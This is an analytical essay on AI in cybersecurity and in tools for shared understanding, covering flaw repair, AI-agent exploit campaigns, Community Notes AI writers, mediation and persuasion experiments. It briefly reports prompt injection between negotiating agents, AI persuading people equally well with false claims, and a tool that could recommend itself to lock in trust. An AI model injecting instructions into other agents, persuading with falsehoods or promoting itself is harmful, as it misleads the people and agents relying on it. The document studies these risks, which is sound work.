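In the column where defenders repair every flaw they find, better searching helps attackers at first, because they start finding flaws that defenders have missed. Once both sides can find nearly every flaw, few are left unrepaired for attackers to use.

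Slow repair weakens this recovery. If defenders repair half or less of what they find, the recovery disappears, and every improvement in searching makes attackers better off. Maintainers had repaired 12 per cent of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard. Many of those reports were recent, so the share should rise with time. But maintainers can fix only so many flaws a month, so reporting flaws faster also lowers the share.

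Old systems are the worst case. If a factory relies on a controller whose manufacturer has gone out of business, nobody will write a repair, and *r* is zero however good the defenders' model is. Venables (2026), in *The Vulnpocalypse*, observes that many organisations have old, unrepaired weaknesses that attackers have never had the time and people to exploit. That protection may disappear as attackers automate their work. Owners of systems that cannot be repaired have to replace them or disconnect them from the internet.

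The model leaves out some of the defenders' advantages. If both sides use similar AI, they will tend to find the same flaws, so prompt repair would protect defenders better than the table suggests. A well-designed network may also stop an intruder who has got past one program. But the model also treats the number of flaws as fixed, although programmers, increasingly with AI's help, keep writing code with new flaws.

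### Attacks during the same months

Attackers used AI on a large scale in 2026. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), a newsletter from the investment firm a16z, summarises an investigation by the security company GreyNoise. On 31 August, one person set a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws that had become public four days earlier, and broke into the first real victim less than four hours after starting from an empty workspace. The main attack began the next morning and compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries, half of them schools.

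The attacker used a cheap open-weight model and flaws that were already public, so neither restricting access to Mythos nor finding more unknown flaws would have prevented the attack. The victims needed protection within four days, but Palo Alto Networks puts the average time to install a patch at 55 days.

Seven weeks later, details of two critical flaws in PHP, a language that about 70 per cent of websites use, leaked before a fix was ready. Amazon's decoy servers recorded attempts to exploit them 12 hours before the fix came out. Even website owners who installed every fix immediately would have been vulnerable during those hours. Amazon's security chief said that AI makes it easier to turn a fix or a public warning into an attack, though this does not establish how much the PHP attackers relied on AI.

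Attackers were getting faster well before April 2026. Help Net Security reports figures from the security company Mandiant showing that the average time attackers took to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to 7 in 2025. The powerful cyber models did not yet exist, so they cannot have caused the fall. The direction of the change is more informative than the exact numbers, because the averages combine flaws that attackers used before any repair existed with flaws they used months afterwards.

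Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Their users applied AI to every stage of an attack, from choosing a target to doing the damage. So criminals had already found many uses for ordinary models before Glasswing began. The study can't show whether attacks have increased since, because it ends in March 2026 and covers only accounts whose activities Anthropic could describe in detail.

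A large backlog of unrepaired flaws may also be less dangerous than it sounds. SC Media's *AI ‘solved’ the wrong half of the vulnerability management lifecycle* argues that a flaw matters to an organisation only if the way its systems are set up lets an attacker reach it. Researchers published more than 40,000 flaws in 2025, whereas the US government's list of flaws that attackers have exploited contains about 1,300 from 2021 onwards. By VulnCheck's count, attackers have used about 1 per cent of the flaws published in 2025. At that rate, they would exploit about 45 of the 4,458 reported flaws that remain unrepaired.

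This is a good reason to repair the reachable flaws first, but it does little to justify relaxing. The 1 per cent figure describes attackers who mostly wrote exploits by hand. They ignored most flaws partly because writing a reliable exploit took skill and time, and AI has reduced how much of each is needed.

### Judging the programmes without a comparison group

There is strong evidence that AI greatly sped up the discovery of flaws. Companies that own their code, outside reviewers and overloaded maintainers all describe the same change, and ordinary security work could not plausibly have grown enough to explain a tenfold increase in a few months. Early access was only partly responsible. Claude Security's customers made their 2,100 repairs, one of the fastest bursts of repair on record, with Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, so they did not need restricted access to Mythos.

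Some of the repairs would also have happened without Glasswing. In September, Garrity found that maintainers had already fixed 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic reported them, about 9 per cent of the 202 repairs the ledger then listed. The true share is probably higher, because other researchers with other models would have found some of the remaining flaws within months.

No one knows whether the programmes reduced the number of successful attacks. Even if attacks rose in 2026, they may have risen less than they would have without Glasswing. Comparing partners with other organisations would not settle this, because Anthropic chose unusually important partners that already had good security. A partner might suffer fewer break-ins simply because it employs 300 security engineers.

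Anthropic could learn more from OSS Scanner by randomizing which projects it scans first. If 200 suitable projects applied, it could scan 100 chosen at random immediately and the other 100 six months later. For those six months, the two groups would differ only by chance and by the scanning. Attacks on so few projects would probably be too rare to compare, but researchers could compare how many serious flaws each group had repaired and how many users were still running vulnerable versions. For the second measure, they could use internet scanning services like the one the print-management attacker used to choose victims. These services already record which versions many public servers run.

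## Tools for shared understanding and for reaching agreements

Tools that help people decide what to believe or reach agreements usually lack two advantages that software repair has. A company that owns a program has a reason to repair it, and its engineers can test whether the repair works. If public track records made politicians a little more honest, even people who never looked at them would benefit. Forethought points out that such tools are most valuable when they reach a lot of people, but most people won't care enough to look for them.

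Some of these tools will sell without public support. Hedge funds already pay for forecasts, and businesses have good reason to pay for quicker negotiation. Forethought expects slower adoption in government and diplomacy, where the stakes may be highest. It also doubts that commercial demand alone will fund confidential monitoring, because the investment comes early and the benefits are widely shared. Success is also harder to measure than in software repair, where a fix can be tested, because no one can observe a treaty that two governments would have signed with a better mediator. Public and charitable money may therefore matter more here than in cybersecurity, although it will be harder to tell whether it made a difference.

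### How four of the tools would work

A reliability tracker samples a public figure's past statements, dates each claim and sorts it as a statement of fact, a prediction or a promise. A language model then checks factual claims against primary sources, predictions against what happened and promises against what the person did. Readers see a separate score for each type of claim and can open the evidence behind it.

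Many claims are too vague for a tracker to score as simply true or false. Suppose a minister said in January that prices would "ease by summer", and three of five equally plausible readings turned out to be true. Forethought suggests averaging across the readings, which would give the claim a score of 0.6. Politicians might respond by saying only dull things or deleting their mistakes, so the tracker would have to give credit for interesting claims and record deletions. People with poor scores might sue, or set up a rival tracker that rates them more favourably.

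Checking 1,000 claims at 5,000 tokens each would take 5 million tokens, which would cost $50 at $10 per million. That is too much for one curious reader, but a newspaper with 100,000 readers could easily afford it.

Context notes add a short, sourced correction to a misleading post. Readers flag the post, a person or an AI model researches it and drafts a note, and other readers rate the draft. The note becomes visible to everyone only if readers who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Forethought estimates that a good AI-written note for a short post would cost between 1 and 10 cents, and would like browsers to show such notes across the internet.

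In automated negotiation, AI delegates of the kind Vaintrob imagines would bargain through a neutral mediator, which receives each side's private limits and looks for a deal between them. Suppose a laboratory would accept as little as $60,000 for sharing its data and a ministry would pay up to $100,000. A mediator that splits the difference proposes $80,000. If the laboratory falsely claims to need $90,000, the price rises to $95,000. But if the ministry also bluffs and claims a limit of $70,000, the mediator finds no deal, and the two sides lose the $40,000 of value that a deal would have created. Economists have proved that no mediator can always remove the incentive to bluff without missing some deals that would benefit both sides.

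Confidential checking lets one party prove it is keeping an agreement without showing its secrets to the other. The parties jointly hire an AI auditor and give it a list of questions. The auditor searches the first party's records, requests anything that seems missing, and sends both parties its answers, along with a judgment of whether anyone tried to mislead it. It then deletes the records.

An AI auditor that checks whether countries are keeping an agreement must be very reliable. Suppose two countries agree to limit the size of AI training runs, and the auditor examines 500 runs a year. If it wrongly flags one in every 100 compliant runs, it will make about five false accusations a year. If real violations happen once every two years and the auditor catches them all, ten out of every eleven accusations will be false. A dishonest country could also give the auditor fabricated records.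 Forethought considers this one of the hardest of these tools to build, and suggests starting with legal and financial audits, where a mistake would do less harm.

### AI-written notes on X

The social network X has tested context notes on a far larger scale than anyone has tested the other three tools. Its Community Notes programme began in 2021, and since September 2025 outside developers have been able to run AI systems that propose notes. Volunteers still decide which notes appear. The scoring method fits a model to all their ratings:

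*predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)*

Here *μ* is the average rating and *i*(rater) is how generous the rater is. The product at the end captures agreement in viewpoint, which mostly follows the political divide between left and right. If only one side likes a note, the product accounts for its good ratings and *i*(note) stays low, but if both sides like it, the product can't account for them and *i*(note) rises. X shows the note once *i*(note) passes a threshold.

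*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports the first independent field test. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the researchers' system wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts. X showed 13 per cent of the AI notes and 18 per cent of the human ones. This comparison disadvantages the AI notes, which usually came later and received fewer ratings, because the scoring method pulls notes with few ratings towards zero. When the researchers used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18), a statistically significant difference. The difference in how many notes would have been shown was not statistically significant.

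Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes get better ratings than human notes across the political spectrum. On a scale from 0 to 100, neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 10 points higher, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 1 point higher. A note needs support from both sides, so the smaller figure may matter more. Critical raters were also more likely to call an AI note unnecessary, often because the system had corrected a joke as if it were a serious claim.

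X's own AI writer now produces more of the Community Notes shown on the platform than all other writers combined. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One model predicts which posts are likely to earn a successful note, two versions of the Grok language model research and draft notes, and further models filter out weak drafts. Another model tracks incoming ratings and deletes notes that are likely to fail. In June 2026 the system wrote 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those shown, while using 22 per cent of the volunteers' ratings. It used about a quarter as many ratings per shown note as the other writers did.

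The number of notes shown per day rose by 86 per cent in the year after AI writers arrived. Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones, since 42 per cent of posts with a successful note had no human proposal. But some of those posts might have received a human note if an AI had not proposed one first. On posts where both X's system and another writer proposed notes, X's system was first 60 per cent of the time, so volunteers may often have seen that a note had already been proposed. Only a trial that kept AI writers away from a random sample of posts could measure the real gain.

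Miller and colleagues cite an earlier study of Community Notes in which reposts fell by 46 per cent once a note appeared. Speed matters because a note cannot undo the reposts made before it appears.

### Mediation and negotiation

The best-known experiment in AI mediation is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, published in 2024. Members of a small group each wrote their opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements that the group might endorse, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The group then criticised the leading draft, and the first model revised it. In tests with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. That is a modest lead, but an AI mediator can also read hundreds of opinions at once, and few organisations can afford to pay a human mediator to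 do the same.

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a similar system that now runs on X. When people flag a post, a language model drafts a collaborative note, and contributors rate the draft. The Habermas Machine looks for wording that a group can accept, but a note also has to be true, and a statement that everyone endorses may still be wrong.

Tests of AI negotiation have mostly used invented scenarios. In 2025, MIT researchers held a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then bargained with each other more than 180,000 times. Friendly agents tended to do better. Some entrants used prompt injection, slipping instructions to the opposing agent into the conversation. A government would have to rule out such tricks before it let an AI agent work on a real treaty. Success in these games is also weak evidence of whether ministers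 would accept the deals.

### When the same skill informs and manipulates

An AI that explains evidence clearly can also argue for whatever its operator wants. The most thorough test so far of how persuasive AI is comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), by researchers from AISI, the University of Oxford and other institutions. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI, and rated it again. The table compares their change of opinion with that of people who chatted about something unrelated.

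| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, had eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children asked people to give the charity some or all of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

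The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up. The correlation between the share of false claims and the feeling that the partner had lied was 0.05.

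Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, which weakens Forethought's hope of making AI better at persuading people of truths than of falsehoods. If the audience can't filter out false claims, the people who build and operate the AI have to do so, or other tools have to check the claims as they arrive.

The effects had also faded when the researchers followed up five to ten months later. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were paid volunteers who spent about 14 minutes talking, and it's hard to get voters to do that. An assistant that someone consults every day is a more serious concern than a single conversation, because it can renew the effect before it fades.

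### The case for putting judgment first

In a 2024 essay for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden argued for improving AI's judgment ahead of its other skills. Hardly anyone with power wants AI to take control or humanity to die out, so he thinks most of the danger comes from "unforced errors". He estimates that an AI takeover would be less than half as likely if people had reasonable beliefs about the risk. Better judgment would help with dangers nobody has yet identified, whereas a vaccine or a software fix addresses only one danger.

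Finnveden also argues for starting early. People who already reason well find it easier to recognise a good method, so an early improvement can lead to others. People may also accept a new method more readily before they know what conclusions it will produce. A political party might agree to let an AI system forecast the effects of tax plans, but it will probably object if the system has already forecast poor results for the party's own plan. Finnveden wants AI companies and governments in particular to see good examples soon, because they will control the strongest models and make many of the most important decisions.

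The argument relies on people acting on what they learn. Two companies may understand that they are moving too fast and still continue, because neither trusts the other to slow down. Better forecasts would not solve that problem without tools for making and checking agreements. Finnveden suspects, but is not confident, that it is good for AI's understanding of the world to develop ahead of its ability to build new technologies.

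### If the tools become cheap to build

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* changes the emphasis of this case. Two years earlier, weak models were the main obstacle. Many useful tools would now work with existing models, but they still need the effort to develop them. As AI takes over more of that effort, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly. The hard parts will be getting people to trust the right tools and making sure the tools are right on questions whose answers are hard to check.

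If this is correct, a grant to build a reliability tracker today achieves little, because an AI system may build a better one in a week in 2028. Forethought would rather see money go to work that cannot be hurried, such as collecting human judgments about wise decisions, and to getting early versions into use so people become familiar with them.

Cheap development also removes a safeguard. A good misinformation tracker currently requires editorial judgment and expert knowledge, which Forethought thinks responsible organisations are more likely to have. Once computing power can replace that judgment and knowledge, a propagandist can build an equally polished tracker.

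The first popular tool may be hard to displace. A mediocre system could recommend itself, disparage its competitors and collect the feedback it needs to stay ahead. Forethought calls this trust lock-in. It considers the objection that encouraging early adoption makes lock-in more likely, but argues that some tool will get the first-mover advantage anyway, and that it would be worse if the people most worried about lock-in didn't compete. This argument is reasonable when a trustworthy tool is ready, but otherwise it is probably safer to pay for outside tests of the tools people already use than to promote a weak one.

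*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an AI system should earn trust by showing that it is competent, making claims that people can check and disprove, and behaving honestly. Competence is much easier to measure in forecasting than in philosophy. On philosophical questions, a system trained to produce answers that people like may become more persuasive without becoming more accurate, and the persuasion experiments suggest that its users would not notice.

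### Do defence-favoured designs work?

Forethought lists the dangers of better coordination. Companies could use it to fix prices or to act together against the public, criminals could organise more easily, and a small group could plan a coup. People might also become more selfish if automatic deals replaced the social habits that reward decent behaviour. Forethought answers that somebody will build these tools anyway, and that careful people who start early can choose designs that favour defence. It acknowledges that it doesn't yet know which designs are best.

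Community Notes can serve as a test, because its designers faced several kinds of opponent. The rules deal well with an outsider who floods X with slanted notes. A new AI writer must first pass automatic checks on 50 notes, covering broken links, abuse and opinionated language. After that, the number of notes it may submit depends on its record:

*hit rate = (notes shown − notes rated unhelpful) / all notes counted*

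A writer with a hit rate of 10 per cent can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20 per cent can submit 500. Human writers would do badly under this rule, because about 10.4 per cent of their notes succeed and 9.0 per cent are rated unhelpful, and the hit rate is the difference, only 1.4 per cent. A propagandist whose notes pleased one side and annoyed the other would soon lose most of the quota, and few readers would see the notes.

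Attackers can also target the raters. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* links to the outlet's investigation of a pro-Conservative influence operation inside the programme. Manipulating the scoring method should be harder than winning a simple vote, because attackers need accounts with a history of disagreeing with each other, but patient attackers could build such accounts.

The design gives much less protection against mistakes that both sides find believable. X's AI writer learns from what raters have called helpful, so it may learn to write notes that merely sound right. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97 per cent of a sample of notes about Covid-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but it was published before AI writers joined. For their own system, they report ratings, views and speed, but not the rate of factual errors. Experts could check a random sample of a few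 hundred AI notes at little cost.

The rules that keep many bad corrections off Community Notes also suppress some true notes. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, which draws on its author's study of election rumours over several election cycles, found that an accurate and neutrally worded note may still fail to win over the raters. Where one side believes that elections are rigged, a system that requires agreement from both sides will often show no note.

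The last possible opponent is the platform's owner, which also sets the rules and operates the largest writer. Its terms forbid outside developers from training a foundation model on X's content, while its own writer uses a version of Grok trained on Community Notes data. However, the company has published the writer's code, the scoring method and the ratings, and its writer has to meet the same quotas as everyone else's. This openness allowed Li and Bakker to recalculate the scores themselves. The owner can still change the rules, but outsiders would probably notice.

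The design protects well against outsiders but less well against shared errors or the platform's owner, and most of its strength comes from being public, which a confidential mediator is not. Two companies could use such a mediator to fix prices as easily as two governments could use it to settle a border, and nobody else could tell the difference. One compromise would be to publish the parties and the subject, keep the offers secret, and let a court open the records. This would expose law-abiding users to some risk of leaks, and it would not stop criminals from running their own copy of the software.

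### Which levers fit, and how little has been spent

Product choices seem to be the strongest lever for tools that need a mass audience. People on X see notes without looking for them, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have introduced similar systems. A regulator or funder could press those platforms to accept AI note writers under public rules and to release their ratings. AI companies could also limit the length and speed of chatbot replies on contested political questions. In the experiments, such limits removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters, though they would leave users with less information.

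Credits would help independent researchers, who need very little compared with cybersecurity work. Li and Bakker stopped at 1,614 notes because their budget for AI models allowed no more. Forethought suggests that organisations with good motives and little money should evaluate tools instead of building them, so grants for auditors are a natural choice. Early access would also help if it let auditors test how well a new model persuades people of falsehoods before its public release.

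Government purchasing suits negotiation and compliance tools, which have few other buyers for their most important uses. Forethought proposes starting with bodies that already have legal access to the records. An inspector general, for example, could use AI to review documents an agency has withheld from the public and judge whether the agency's reasons were valid. The documents would stay inside the inspector's systems, and staff could compare the AI's judgments with their own before relying on it. Prizes are less suitable, except for narrow tasks such as writing notes that both sides will accept.

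Contests for these tools have so far been tiny. A 2024 essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy offered $25,000. In early 2025, the funding platform Manifund and Elicit, a company that makes AI research tools, held a one-day hackathon on AI for better reasoning. About 40 people came, the judges assessed nine projects, and three winners shared $10,000. The AI Cyber Challenge's prize money was more than 800 times the combined total for these two contests, though that total excludes what companies and research groups spend on their own projects.

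One of the hackathon's winning tools looked for errors serious enough to justify retracting a scientific paper. A reader who tried it found that it gave one paper a 90 per cent retraction score despite rating most of the paper as fine. The organisers acknowledged that none of the projects had a clear path to being used.
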